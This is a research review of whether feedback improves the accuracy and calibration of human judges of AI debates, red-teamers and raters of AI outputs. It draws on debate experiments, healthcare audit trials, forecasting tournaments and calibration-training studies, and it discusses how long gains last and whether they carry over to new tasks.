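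The analysis covered 369 online participants, who judged one debate each and earned an extra $0.50 if they identified the culprit. Before the main debate, everyone completed a practice round and received immediate feedback. The devices still moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Switching a device from one side to the other would change a side's chance of winning by about 17 points. Each of the four devices seemed to help the side that used it, but the experiment was too small to establish the effect of any single one.

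The researchers had screened the debates with six AI models and kept only those in which a rhetorical device swayed at least one model and put off none, so the effect might be smaller for rhetoric not selected this way. Still, the result shows that one practice round with feedback doesn't make judges immune to rhetoric.

The experiment doesn't show that feedback is useless, because all participants had the practice round and we can't tell whether the effect would have been larger without it. Participants also learn very little from a single practice result. If jargon were equally common on both sides, people who always believed the side with more of it would be right about half the time, so about half of them would finish the practice round thinking their method worked.

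An accuracy score might not reveal the problem, even after many debates. Suppose a judge is right in 52% of debates without any rhetorical device. If devices affect this judge by the average amount, the judge will be right in about 61% of debates where the honest side uses one and 43% where the dishonest side does. With equal numbers of each, the overall score is still 52%. To discover the weakness, the judge would need to see separate results for the two kinds of debate, much as a rater needs to see misses and false alarms separately. Reliably detecting a 17-point difference in one person would take about 130 debates of each kind, so measuring it across a group and warning everyone would be more practical.

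Other results suggest what such a warning might contain. The 88 participants who correctly identified the side using a device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among the 242 who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

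These are associations, and the first two may just mean that more careful readers did better. People also answered the questions about bias after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. But researchers control the order in which the sides speak, and feedback about its effect would be easy to give. Judges who learned that they tend to favour the first speaker could reread the second speaker's case before deciding. Liu and colleagues propose checklists that would make judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments, but have not tested them.

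### Hearing from other judges

When researchers don't want to reveal the answers, they can let judges talk to one another. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In a series of experiments, 507 people each judged a single debate or consultancy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft.

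Among people who judged alone, reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while reading a consultancy had no significant effect. In another condition, groups of two to four people read a debate, gave their own verdicts, and then discussed it for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. When one person discussed the debate with two AI models instead, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, not a significant change.

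Judges learn from a discussion whether others agree with them, which is a kind of feedback, but not whether they are right. If most of the group has made the same mistake, agreement will reinforce it. The meetings in New York were different because participants discussed debates after learning the correct answers, and could ask what they should have noticed. Carro and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that discussion alone can replace the correct answers. It can't show whether learning the answers would have helped the judges, since each person judged only one debate and couldn't apply the lesson to a later one.

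Combining separate verdicts worked better than discussion. When the researchers pooled people's individual verdicts after reading a debate, groups were right 62.5% of the time by simple majority and 65.3% when more confident judges counted for more. But confidence was only a rough guide to accuracy. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all verdicts. The scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so 85 doesn't strictly mean an 85% chance of being right, but anyone who read it that way would have trusted these judges too much.

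### Red-teamers have two jobs

None of these debate experiments involved red-teamers, so their results apply to red-teaming only by analogy. Red-teamers both find failures and rate how harmful they are, and feedback could affect these two tasks quite differently.

Red-teamers see the model's reply within seconds and can then try something else, much as Li and Steyvers's participants could when they learned when to trust an AI. They would probably improve with practice on a particular model even if their employer never told them how they did. Extra feedback could still help by showing them faults they hadn't looked for, which the model's replies don't reveal.

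The closest evidence comes from an IBM project by Rosenthal and colleagues. After receiving feedback and other help, annotators wrote conversations that were harder for an AI system, but they were not trying to make it behave harmfully.

Red-teamers' success rates can also rise without any learning. As in crowd work, the average can rise because the weakest people leave. Someone can also raise their own rate by repeating the same discovery with small variations. A fair test would follow the same people throughout, count the distinct failures they find in a fixed time, and keep the model version unchanged.

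Leaderboards that count every success have the same problem, because they give red-teamers a reason to exploit one known weakness repeatedly when the developer would learn more from a new one. Leaderboards may motivate people, as the ranking of debate judges was meant to, but they also direct attention to a person's standing, which Kluger and DeNisi associated with smaller gains from feedback.

Rating the harm is much more like ordinary annotation. A red-teamer might call an alarming answer a serious failure when it is too inaccurate to help anyone do harm, or pass an answer that looks innocuous to a layperson but contains the detail a malicious user lacked. The red-teamer wouldn't learn of either mistake without a second opinion from someone who knows the subject.

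Pay can make this worse. The former Outlier worker who went unpaid when the model didn't give the kind of answer sought had a financial reason to see success in a borderline case. Paying for successes may therefore lower red-teamers' threshold for calling an output harmful, while their results seem to show that they are improving. Having someone else rate the outputs, without knowing who elicited them or what that person will be paid, would remove that incentive.

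Employers might use agreement between raters as a substitute for a correct answer, but it can look impressive when nobody has any skill. Suppose two raters each call 10% of outputs harmful, at random. They will both say "harmless" 0.9 × 0.9 of the time and both say "harmful" 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, so they will agree on 82% of outputs. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

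kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the two raters actually agreed on 90% of outputs, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Telling a red-teamer that they agreed with their colleagues 90% of the time would make the agreement seem much stronger. Even a high kappa only means that raters share a standard, and they might all underestimate the same kind of harm.

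### A trial that could answer the question

A trial for debate judges would randomly assign people to three groups that judge the same debates. The first group would never learn the answers. The second would see the correct answer after each debate, and the third would also see a track record of their accuracy in each confidence band. Everyone would judge the same number of debates, so that practice could not explain a difference between groups. They would then judge a final set without feedback. Some debates should have an honest side that is less polished than its opponent, and the researchers should record both what judges decide and when they stop.

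The trial would have to be larger than most debate experiments. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, takes about 900 judgements in each group:

7.84 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900

This assumes that the judgements are independent, but some people are better judges than others. If each person judged 20 debates in the final set, with a modest correlation of 0.05 between that person's results, the requirement would nearly double, to about 1,760 judgements per group from 88 people. Splitting the 154 human debates of Michael and colleagues into two equal groups would have reliably detected only differences of about 15 points or more. Detecting an effect on calibration might take fewer judges if that effect is larger, and the persistent overconfidence suggests it could be.

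A trial with red-teamers would need to measure separately how well they find failures and how well they judge outputs. All of them would see the model's replies as usual, and a randomly chosen half would also be told how often specialists had confirmed the failures they reported and how many harmful outputs they had passed as safe. The researchers would then count the distinct failures each group found in a fixed time on an unchanged model. They would also have both groups give probability ratings to the same new outputs, and compare the groups' misses, false alarms and calibration, using verdicts specialists had given beforehand as the standard.

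Feedback could easily have different effects on how well red-teamers find failures and how well they rate them. Red-teamers who learn that specialists rejected many of their reports may get better at recognising serious harm but report fewer unusual cases, including some that would have mattered. Others may find more failures without rating them any better. A trial that measured only the number of successful attempts would not detect either effect.

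## Which raters gain most from feedback?

An employer with a limited supply of gold items might want to save feedback for the raters who will benefit most. Those could be the least accurate raters, the most overconfident, the newest, or people with a mistaken belief that feedback could correct. The best evidence suggests that the last group gains most, but there isn't much of it. No studies seem to compare these groups among professional raters of AI outputs, so the evidence below comes from related settings, mainly healthcare and online experiments.

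### Why weak raters improve without help

Raters who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next, even if nobody gives them feedback. Suppose every rater in a large group is truly 70% accurate, and each judges 20 gold items. By luck alone, the quarter with the lowest scores will average about 57%, and the quarter with the highest scores about 83%. If everyone then judges 20 new items, both quarters will average about 70%. An employer who had given feedback only to the lowest quarter would see a 13-point improvement, although the feedback had done nothing. An employer who dismissed the lowest quarter for inaccuracy would also be mistaken, because those raters are as accurate as the rest.

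Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is weaker when raters really do differ in skill:

expected retest score = group average + r × (first score − group average)

Here r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill. If raters' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points around an average of 70%, r is 0.5 for a 20-item test, and raters who scored 50% would average about 60% on a retest. With 200 items, r would be 0.91, and raters who scored 50% would average about 52% on a retest.

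*Moving the mean with feedback* (Linder, 2016) retells a story by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman about a flight instructor who believed in criticism because trainees almost always flew better after being criticised for a bad manoeuvre. Kahneman asked the officers present to each throw two coins at a target behind them. Those who missed badly with the first coin generally got closer with the second, and those who came close with the first generally did worse.

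To rule out regression to the mean, researchers need a control group of people who performed equally poorly at the start. Linder describes one such trial, in which Hallsworth and colleagues studied about 1,500 general practices in England that prescribed a lot of antibiotics. The Chief Medical Officer wrote to a randomly chosen set of these practices about their high prescribing. Over the next six months, they wrote 127 antibiotic prescriptions per 1,000 people, compared with 131 in the practices that got no letter. Both groups had started high and would have drifted back towards the average by about the same amount, so the letter probably caused the difference.

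### The least accurate

Healthcare provides the largest body of evidence on whether weak performers gain more. In "audit and feedback", someone measures how often health professionals follow recommended practice and then shows them the results. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed 292 randomised trials of this method in its latest review, *Audit and feedback* (2026). The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0 to 8.6 points. An average that gave larger trials more weight was 6.2 points (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2).

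Most of these trials combined feedback with other help, such as training or reminders. They also measured what clinicians did rather than how well they could judge. A doctor may know that an antibiotic is unnecessary and prescribe it anyway.

Feedback had larger effects where performance had been worse at the start, partly because people who already follow recommended practice 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points. On average, feedback multiplied the odds of following recommended practice by 1.47. That would raise a group that started at 50% to about 60%, but one that started at 90% only to 93%.

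The finding also comes from comparing whole trials, so it may not hold for individuals within them. Ivers, Grimshaw and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in 62 earlier trials in *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?*. They warned that feedback could produce a large gain at a hospital with poor average performance because its best doctors respond well, while its worst doctors ignore it. Such patterns can also change as trials accumulate. In the 2014 analysis, feedback worked better when people received it repeatedly, but in the 2026 review, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects.

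The weakest raters may need more than feedback. Ivers and Foy (2025), in *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change*, write that feedback is unlikely to help when there is little room for improvement, but that people with a great deal to improve may also need more intensive help. For example, a rater who can't follow a mathematical proof won't learn to do so by hearing that their verdict was wrong.

Research on psychotherapists comes closer to comparing individuals, but its results conflict. Delgadillo, Nissen-Lie and colleagues write in *An examination of therapists’ professional characteristics as moderators* that earlier work had shown that feedback about patients' progress narrows the gap between more and less effective therapists. But *The impact of measurement based care at scale* (2025) reports the opposite after clinicians began routinely tracking their patients' outcomes. Of 80 clinicians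 with enough data, 76 improved, and those with the best results beforehand improved most. The study compared results before and after the change, so something else may have caused the improvement. But regression to the mean can't explain why the best clinicians gained most, because it would have pulled their results down.

Feedback can also make strong performers worse. Linder warns that doctors who learn that they order fewer scans than their colleagues may feel free to order more. If poor performers improve while good ones slip, the average can stay the same. Likewise, a highly accurate rater who learns that most colleagues do worse might check less carefully. Linder thinks that expressing approval can prevent this. In a trial by Linder's team, the best doctors received the message "You are a Top Performer".

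Doctors in that trial also improved without feedback. Inappropriate antibiotic prescribing in the control group fell by 11 points, from 24% to 13%, which Linder attributes to doctors knowing that researchers were watching them. Among doctors who received regular comparisons with top performers, it fell by 16 points, from 20% to 4%.

### The most overconfident

Overconfidence is common even among professionals. In *Health professionals’ perceptions about their clinical performance*, 72 intensive care professionals estimated their performance on four measures of pain management. They overestimated it in 53.8% of cases and underestimated it in 13.5%.

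*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether feedback helps people who overestimate themselves. Its 249 online participants answered difficult logic questions, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right two-thirds of the time. After six questions, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct. They then answered four more questions. About half of the participants were shown the correct answers to these four, with explanations of any mistakes, and the others got no feedback. Everyone then answered another six questions and made another estimate.

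In the first round, 73% of the lowest-scoring quarter overestimated their scores, compared with 11% of the highest-scoring quarter. Psychologists call this the Dunning–Kruger effect. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) defines it as a tendency for people with low ability to overestimate that ability. The usual explanation is that unskilled people also lack the insight to judge their own work. The pattern can also arise when everyone has the same insight and guesses a middling score, because low scorers will then overestimate themselves and high scorers will underestimate themselves.

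*Skill and self-knowledge* supports this simpler explanation. The researchers measured people's skill on a separate block of trials, so that bad luck on one set of questions could not make someone look both unskilled and overconfident. The Dunning–Kruger pattern still appeared, but it came overwhelmingly from differences in performance. Differences in self-insight contributed almost nothing or slightly reduced it.

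After the feedback, people who had overestimated themselves improved from 46% to 51% accuracy, a change that was not statistically significant. People who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%, a statistically significant drop. He et al. suggest that the underestimators became overconfident or lost trust in the AI after seeing it make mistakes.

Regression to the mean could produce much the same result. In an imaginary group that gets no feedback, everyone has a true accuracy of 57%, the average in the experiment. Half of them guess that they got three questions right and half guess four, regardless of their actual scores. The table compares this group with the real participants who received feedback.

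| | Real group, before feedback | Real group, after feedback | Imaginary group, first round | Imaginary group, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of people who first overestimated their score | 46% | 51% | 37% | 57% |
| Accuracy of people who first underestimated their score | 73% | 55% | 78% | 57% |
| Average error in self-estimate, among both | 1.67 questions | 1.14 questions | 1.43 questions | 1.01 questions |

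People in the imaginary group appear to become better judges of themselves, although they have learned nothing. The feedback may still have helped some real participants or harmed others. Testing this would require comparing overestimators who got feedback with overestimators who didn't, and doing the same for underestimators, but the researchers compared each group with its own earlier results. When they compared everyone who got feedback with everyone who didn't, they found no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.122). They think gains and losses cancelled out, but the result would look the same if feedback had no effect on anybody.

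He and colleagues also report that better self-assessment accounted for 59% of the overestimators' improvement in accuracy. This figure is hard to interpret because they measured self-assessment by subtracting a person's actual score from the estimated one, so a higher score reduces overestimation even if the estimate stays the same. If people's scores and estimates had changed independently and by similar amounts, the same calculation would have given about 50%.

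### What better calibration is worth

*The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) provides firmer evidence that calibration is useful to people who work with an AI assistant, as some raters do. In the study, 732 people looked at 160 photographs and stated the probability that each person shown was over 21. A randomly chosen group of 493 also saw an AI's prediction for half of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of the people who worked alone.

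Seeing the AI's predictions raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. To find out who gained most, the researchers measured each person's ability and calibration on the photographs that everyone judged without help. They measured calibration as the gap between a person's average confidence and accuracy. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 1.4 points more from the AI, or 20% of the average benefit.

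People of low ability also gained more than people of high ability. The researchers' estimates give this equation for the gain in percentage points, with ability and calibration measured in standard deviations from the average:

gain from AI = 6.16 − 2.16 × ability + 1.35 × calibration

The table shows the results for people one standard deviation above or below average on each measure.

| | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
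|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 7.0 points | 9.7 points |
| High ability | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |

The people who gained most were poor at the task and knew it. Overconfidence hurt people mainly when the AI was right, presumably because they overruled it, and underconfidence hurt them mainly when the AI was wrong. About 80% of participants were overconfident when they worked alone, so many could have used the AI better.

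This doesn't show that feedback would have helped them, because participants never learned the correct answers during the task and the researchers measured calibration without trying to change it. Well-calibrated people may also have other traits that help them use AI, such as being more careful, though the result held when the researchers accounted for scores on a reasoning test. Caplin and colleagues leave open whether people can learn this calibration, and who would learn it best.

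Even if they can, the gain may be modest. If calibration does cause the extra benefit, and feedback improves a rater's calibration by a full standard deviation, the rater would gain about 1.4 points of accuracy when working with an AI like this one. Without AI help, better-calibrated people were hardly more accurate than others of the same ability. The stated confidence of better-calibrated raters would still be more useful to an employer who combines several raters' probabilities.

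### Novices and experts

Novices have more to learn, but experts may be better able to work out why they were wrong. Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback works better on familiar tasks, which gives some reason to expect experts to benefit more. In trials of audit and feedback, Ivers and colleagues estimated a gain of 11.0 points for doctors and 23.7 points for other health professionals. This seems to suggest that novices gain more, but only 16 of the 98 comparisons involved other professionals, and an experienced nurse or pharmacist is not a novice.

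Experts can also have false beliefs. Milička and colleagues describe a study in which new and experienced teachers tried to identify AI-written essays among those of students learning English. Both groups were overconfident. The new teachers generally couldn't tell the difference, and the experienced ones did slightly better with good essays but failed with weak ones. The proposed explanation was that experienced teachers did not realise an AI could write a poor essay. An experienced rater could be making a similar mistake, and a few corrected examples might be enough to reveal it.

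Background knowledge may help people use feedback, though the evidence from the Czech experiment is weak. Among participants who received feedback, those who had studied computer science were significantly more accurate than those from the humanities or natural sciences. Without feedback, there was no significant difference. Only 11 of the 254 participants had a computer science background, so a few unusually good individuals could have produced this result. How often people used AI did not predict their accuracy, with or without feedback.

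### People with a mistaken belief

In the same experiment, only people without feedback were consistently wrong, which is the clearest sign that feedback can correct a false belief. Some of their very low scores could be due to chance. If 127 people, half the sample, had guessed on all 17 pairs, about three would have got four or fewer right. But chance is unlikely to explain why readability also misled people more when they had no feedback.

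Milička and colleagues assigned people to groups at random rather than selecting anyone for a low score, so regression to the mean can't account for the difference between the groups. But because participants took no test beforehand, nobody can tell who in the feedback group started with the false belief or how much each of them gained.

Even after a lot of feedback, some people don't fully correct a false belief. When Li and Steyvers gave people an AI that was more likely to be wrong when it was highly confident, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with under 15% in each of the other conditions. The learners and non-learners started with similar beliefs. The study used a slope to measure how participants responded to the AI's confidence. By the end, the learners' average slope was −2.15, which means they had correctly reversed their original belief. The non-learners'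 average slope was 0.01, which means they had stopped believing that a confident AI was more likely to be right but hadn't learned that it was more likely to be wrong.

The 44% figure is approximate. The researchers counted people as non-learners if they were right in no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, and someone whose true accuracy had reached 70% would fall into that category 23% of the time. An employer also can't use this split to predict who will learn. The learners adjusted their beliefs more after each result, but the researchers estimated this from the same trials they used to identify the learners. The experiment also had no control group, because everyone received feedback.

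An employer could look for raters' mistaken beliefs by scoring each type of gold item separately. A rater who gets only 5 out of 20 right on fluent answers with invented citations is probably not just guessing, since a guesser would do that badly only about 2% of the time. The rater may be taking a citation as proof that an answer is sound. But if 100 raters guessed on five types of item, about ten of their 500 scores would be that low by chance, so the employer should confirm the pattern with new items before concluding that the rater has a false belief.

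### A fair comparison

Researchers could find out who gains most by testing all raters before the trial and splitting them into a stronger and a weaker half. They would randomly choose who gets feedback within each half, then test everyone on new items. Regression to the mean would affect weak raters equally with or without feedback, so any difference between those two groups would be due to the feedback. The same design would work for overconfident raters, or for new and experienced ones.

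Such a trial has to be even larger than the one proposed for debate judges. Detecting that weak raters gain 5 points more than strong ones takes about 3,600 independent judgements per group, four times as many as detecting an average gain of 5 points. This is because weak and strong raters each provide only half the judgements, and the difference between their gains carries the uncertainty of both estimates.

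An employer who can't withhold feedback from anyone could still avoid the worst of the problem by testing raters on two sets of gold items before the feedback starts. The employer would use the first set to identify the weak raters and the second to measure their starting accuracy. In the example where everyone is truly 70% accurate, the raters in the lowest quarter on the first set would average about 70% on the second, so the apparent 13-point gain would disappear. Ordinary practice could still raise their later scores, and the employer couldn't distinguish that from the effect of feedback without a group that received none.

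## How long do the gains last, and do they carry over to new tasks?

A gain from feedback can disappear in three ways. Raters who relied on the corrections may slip back as soon as they stop. Raters may forget what they learned over weeks or months. Or they may remember all of it, but it doesn't apply to a new task or AI model. Most of the evidence on these questions comes from general-knowledge quizzes, forecasting and exam marking, not from professional raters of AI outputs. The gains described earlier for AI-made text, pictures and voices all come from tests during the training or straight after it.

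To measure how much of a gain lasts, researchers need an untrained group as well as a trained one, and they need to test both groups twice:

share of gain kept = (trained group's lead at the later test) / (trained group's lead straight after training)

Suppose raters who got feedback score 75% straight afterwards, and raters who got none score 65%. Two months later, the first group scores 73%, and the second has risen to 68% with more practice. The first group's score has fallen by only 2 points, but its lead has shrunk from 10 points to 5, so half of the gain from feedback remains. Very few studies report all four scores.

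### Most of the learning comes early

In the best-known experiments on calibration feedback, almost all of the improvement followed the first round of feedback. In the first experiment in *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), participants completed 11 sessions of 200 questions each, stating how likely each of their answers was to be right. After every session they received detailed feedback on their calibration. They never learned the correct answers, so the feedback could teach them how sure to be but not new facts. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before the training.

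Such fast learning suggests that people learned something simple, such as saying 85% when they feel certain, which is easy to remember but doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, tested this by comparing calibration feedback with a lesson on the subject. Their 84 students judged which of two periods the artworks on a series of slides came from. After 100 slides, one group saw their own calibration charts and got advice on using probabilities, mainly to avoid extreme ones. Another group attended a 30-minute art history lecture and took a short quiz, and a third did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides.

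| | Overconfidence, hard slides | Accuracy, hard slides | Overconfidence, easy slides | Accuracy, easy slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 points | 56% → 58% | 4.2 → −2.2 points | 73% → 75% |
| Art history lesson | 17.6 → 18.4 points | 57% → 71% | 4.1 → 11.2 points | 74% → 81% |
| Neither | 18.8 → 16.8 points | 58% → 60% | 4.9 → 2.3 points | 75% → 79% |

Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence on the hard slides but did not improve discrimination. The lesson greatly improved discrimination on the hard slides, but it made people more overconfident on the easy ones because their confidence rose more than their accuracy. A lesson on spotting invented citations might likewise make raters better at finding them but too confident in their judgments.

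Students took the second test in the same two-hour session and could consult their charts or lecture notes during it. The experiment therefore shows that people can apply what they have just learned to new items, but not that they will remember it.

### Testing people again months later

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff later invited their trained participants back for another test, reported in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980). Fifteen of the original 24 gave usable answers. Some had finished a three-session course three to six months earlier, and the others had finished the 11-session course a year earlier. They and 12 untrained people answered 500 questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami had more inhabitants.

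The trained group was still better calibrated. Its average calibration score (the reliability part of the Brier score) was 0.0055, compared with 0.0118 for the untrained group. These scores correspond to typical gaps between confidence and accuracy of roughly 7 and 11 percentage points. The trained group claimed to be certain of only 10% of its answers and was right on 96% of those, while the untrained group claimed to be certain of 22% and was right on 85% of those.

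The effect of the training seems to have lasted, but the comparison is weak. The untrained people came from a state employment office and had taken no earlier test, so we don't know how the two groups compared before the training. The researchers also asked only the people who already knew about calibration to be as well calibrated as they could. Eight of the 24 trained people did not take part, and they may have been less interested in the subject than those who did.

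Lichtenstein and Fischhoff raised a further problem, which matters more for raters. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence doesn't change as much as their accuracy. The trained group got about 67% of the new questions right, almost exactly what it had scored in its last round of training. It may simply have been lucky to get a test of the same difficulty. To measure how far confidence follows difficulty, the researchers split the questions into an easy half and a hard half and calculated:

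sensitivity = (confidence on easy − confidence on hard) / (accuracy on easy − accuracy on hard)

The ideal value is 1. Untrained people averaged 0.37 and trained people averaged 0.30, but the difference was not significant. Training seems to have lowered people's confidence overall without making them better at noticing which questions were hard.

A rater can become miscalibrated on new work without forgetting what the feedback taught them. Suppose they have learned to be 65% confident on average in work where they are right 65% of the time, and their sensitivity is 0.30. If they move to easier work, where they are right 80% of the time, their confidence will rise by only 0.30 × 15, or 4.5 points, leaving them about 10 points underconfident. On harder work, where they are right 55% of the time, their confidence will fall by 3 points to 62%, so they will be 7 points overconfident.

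The same study tested eight people who knew the research on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves. All eight were underconfident, by an average of 6.8 points, and as a group they were no better calibrated than the untrained people. But they adjusted to difficulty better than either of the other groups, with a sensitivity of 0.60. They had apparently overcorrected for overconfidence. Raters who are told that people are usually overconfident, but never see their own record, could do the same.

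### Nine months of forecasting

Forecasting tournaments provide much larger trials, with random assignment. The US government's intelligence research agency, IARPA, sponsored a contest in which teams of researchers recruited volunteers to predict world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial in which some randomly chosen volunteers took about 45 minutes of training at the start of the forecasting year. The most effective version taught them to ask how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for biases such as overconfidence.

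*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers four tournament years. The trained forecasters had better Brier scores in every year, by 6% to 12%. In the first year, those who took this version of the training averaged 0.38 and untrained forecasters averaged 0.42. (These scores run from 0 to 2, so for a question with two possible outcomes they are twice what they would be on the scale used in the earlier examples.) Both groups became more accurate over the course of each year, and the trained group was still ahead at the end.

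Training also reduced overconfidence, and Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) found no sign that this benefit faded. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, they analysed almost 500,000 forecasts from three of those years. Among people who worked alone, overconfidence was 4.3 percentage points without training and 2.0 with it. Most of the difference came from confidence, which was 1.4 points lower in the trained group, while accuracy was 0.8 points higher. In teams, overconfidence was 2.8 points without training and 0.7 with it, but this difference was not statistically significant on its own.

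These trials support a benefit over about nine months, the length of each tournament year. They don't show that the effects of an hour's training last for years, although they are sometimes read that way, because forecasters could reopen the training modules whenever they liked, the researchers revised the training every year, and returning forecasters stayed in the same group.

They also provide more evidence about instruction than about feedback. The training was mostly teaching, though it included a short quiz with feedback on accuracy. Every group, trained or not, could see its members' Brier scores throughout, and the researchers updated them whenever a question closed.

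If a year of seeing their scores had given forecasters lasting skill, untrained veterans should have beaten untrained newcomers on the next year's questions. In the second year, both groups averaged 0.39 (lower is better). In the third, the veterans did slightly worse, at 0.36 compared with 0.33, though some of the newcomers had already forecast for rival research teams. Moore and colleagues likewise found that people with more years in the tournament were no better calibrated. The veterans had chosen to return, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it doesn't support the idea that scores alone produce lasting skill. Geopolitical feedback is also much slower than feedback on a gold item, which a rater can get within seconds. Questions stayed open for an average of 114 days, by which time a forecaster may not remember the reasoning behind an early forecast.

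### Exam markers

Marking essays and language exams is closer to rating AI answers, because markers judge open-ended writing against a standard. But their training rarely uses feedback alone. According to *Feedback on teachers' text assessment*, earlier programmes for markers of students' writing lasted several days and combined accuracy feedback with practice texts, videos and discussions with experts. A marker who stayed accurate afterwards might have learned from any of these.

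*Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment* (2022) compared markers who received individual feedback once with markers who received it twice. Those who received it twice showed less "misfit", meaning that their marks were closer to what a statistical model predicted for them. Their reduction in severity or leniency, the tendency to mark everyone too low or too high, also lasted, while the markers who received feedback once had a lasting reduction in misfit. Severity is much like a decision threshold, so the study suggests that repeated feedback can produce a lasting change in how strict people are. But because a different benefit lasted in each group, it is hard to conclude that a second round makes gains last longer in general.

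### Moving to a different task

Calibration training transfers unevenly to new tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 11 training sessions led to modest improvements on several related tasks and none on two others. This matters for a company whose raters switch between subjects such as medical answers and computer code, because a gain on one may not help with the next.

Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, studied 54 current and recent petroleum engineering students to test whether gains from training carry over to a new subject. For each question, participants gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the right number. Among those who later received feedback, the ranges initially contained the right number 42% of the time. After calibration feedback and advice to give wider ranges, that rose to 59% on new general-knowledge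 questions. When the same people then answered petroleum engineering questions in the same format, their ranges contained the right number 50% of the time.

How much of the gain carried over depends on the comparison. Compared with their own first test, people in the trained group kept 8 of the 17 points they had gained (about 47%). Compared with the control group, which did almost equally well on the petroleum questions, they kept none. Both results are uncertain because the groups had only 25 and 29 people, and more of the control group had already studied calibration. Babadimas and colleagues suggest that people may not have realised that the lesson applied to their own field. If so, an employer could help by telling raters to use what they learned when the subject changes.

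People can also apply a lesson too widely. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, studied 70 Canadian analysts who took a commercial course lasting three to four hours. The course included repeated tests, each followed by the correct answers and feedback on calibration. The analysts also took separate tests on city populations, one about a week before the course and another about two days after it, on average.

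On one task, analysts gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right number. They were overconfident before the course and better calibrated afterwards. On the other, they judged statements true or false and said how confident they were. They were already underconfident on this task, and the course made them more so. Improvement on one task was not associated with improvement on the other. The course seems to have taught the analysts to be less confident about everything, which helped only where they had been overconfident. Rating outputs as sound or faulty is much more like the true-or-false task. The study had no untrained group, but the researchers matched the questions before and after the course for difficulty or familiarity, so harder questions probably don't explain the result.

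An earlier experiment by Bornstein and Zickafoose, which Babadimas and colleagues describe, fits the same explanation. Training on general-knowledge questions reduced people's overconfidence about their eyewitness memory, but didn't improve their overall calibration or their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Thresholds can carry over too. Szalma (1997) trained people on vigilance tasks, in which they watched for signals, and gave them feedback on their performance. On some tasks, the feedback made people respond more cautiously, and they stayed more cautious when they switched to a different task. On another, it had no effect on caution. More cautious people usually report fewer signals, so raters who learned caution on a project full of false alarms might miss more faults on their next one.

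The most encouraging result comes from an app that gave people less than 30 minutes of general calibration training. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, 153 business students then made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the training, which had nothing to do with football, modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores. The analysis compared participants with similar characteristics. The researchers urge caution because the effect was small and no earlier study had found a similar one.

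### When the model changes

AI outputs change whenever the developer releases a new model, a problem that exam markers mostly don't face. A cue that helped raters find one model's errors may be useless with the next. For example, learning to look for merged fingers helps people spot fake pictures only as long as image generators keep making that mistake.

The effect can be large even if raters remember everything. Suppose a rater used to catch half of all faulty answers. Feedback then taught them to check every citation, so they now catch every answer with an invented one, and still catch half of the other faulty answers. If q is the share of faulty answers that contain an invented citation, and m is the share of the others that the rater catches, then:

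share of faults caught = q + (1 − q) × m

With the old model, 60% of faulty answers contained an invented citation, so the rater caught 80% of faulty answers (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5). If the developer largely fixed that problem and the share dropped to 10%, the rater would catch 55% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). The gain from feedback would shrink from 30 points to 5.

The gain could even become a loss. A rater who now thinks an answer with genuine citations is probably sound may read the rest less carefully. If they catch only 30% of the other faults, they would still catch 72% of all faults in the old model's answers, well above the original 50%, but only 37% in the new model's. Gold items made from the old model's answers would hide the problem, because the rater would still score 72% on them. An employer therefore needs gold items made from the new model's answers, both to measure raters and to correct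 their habits.

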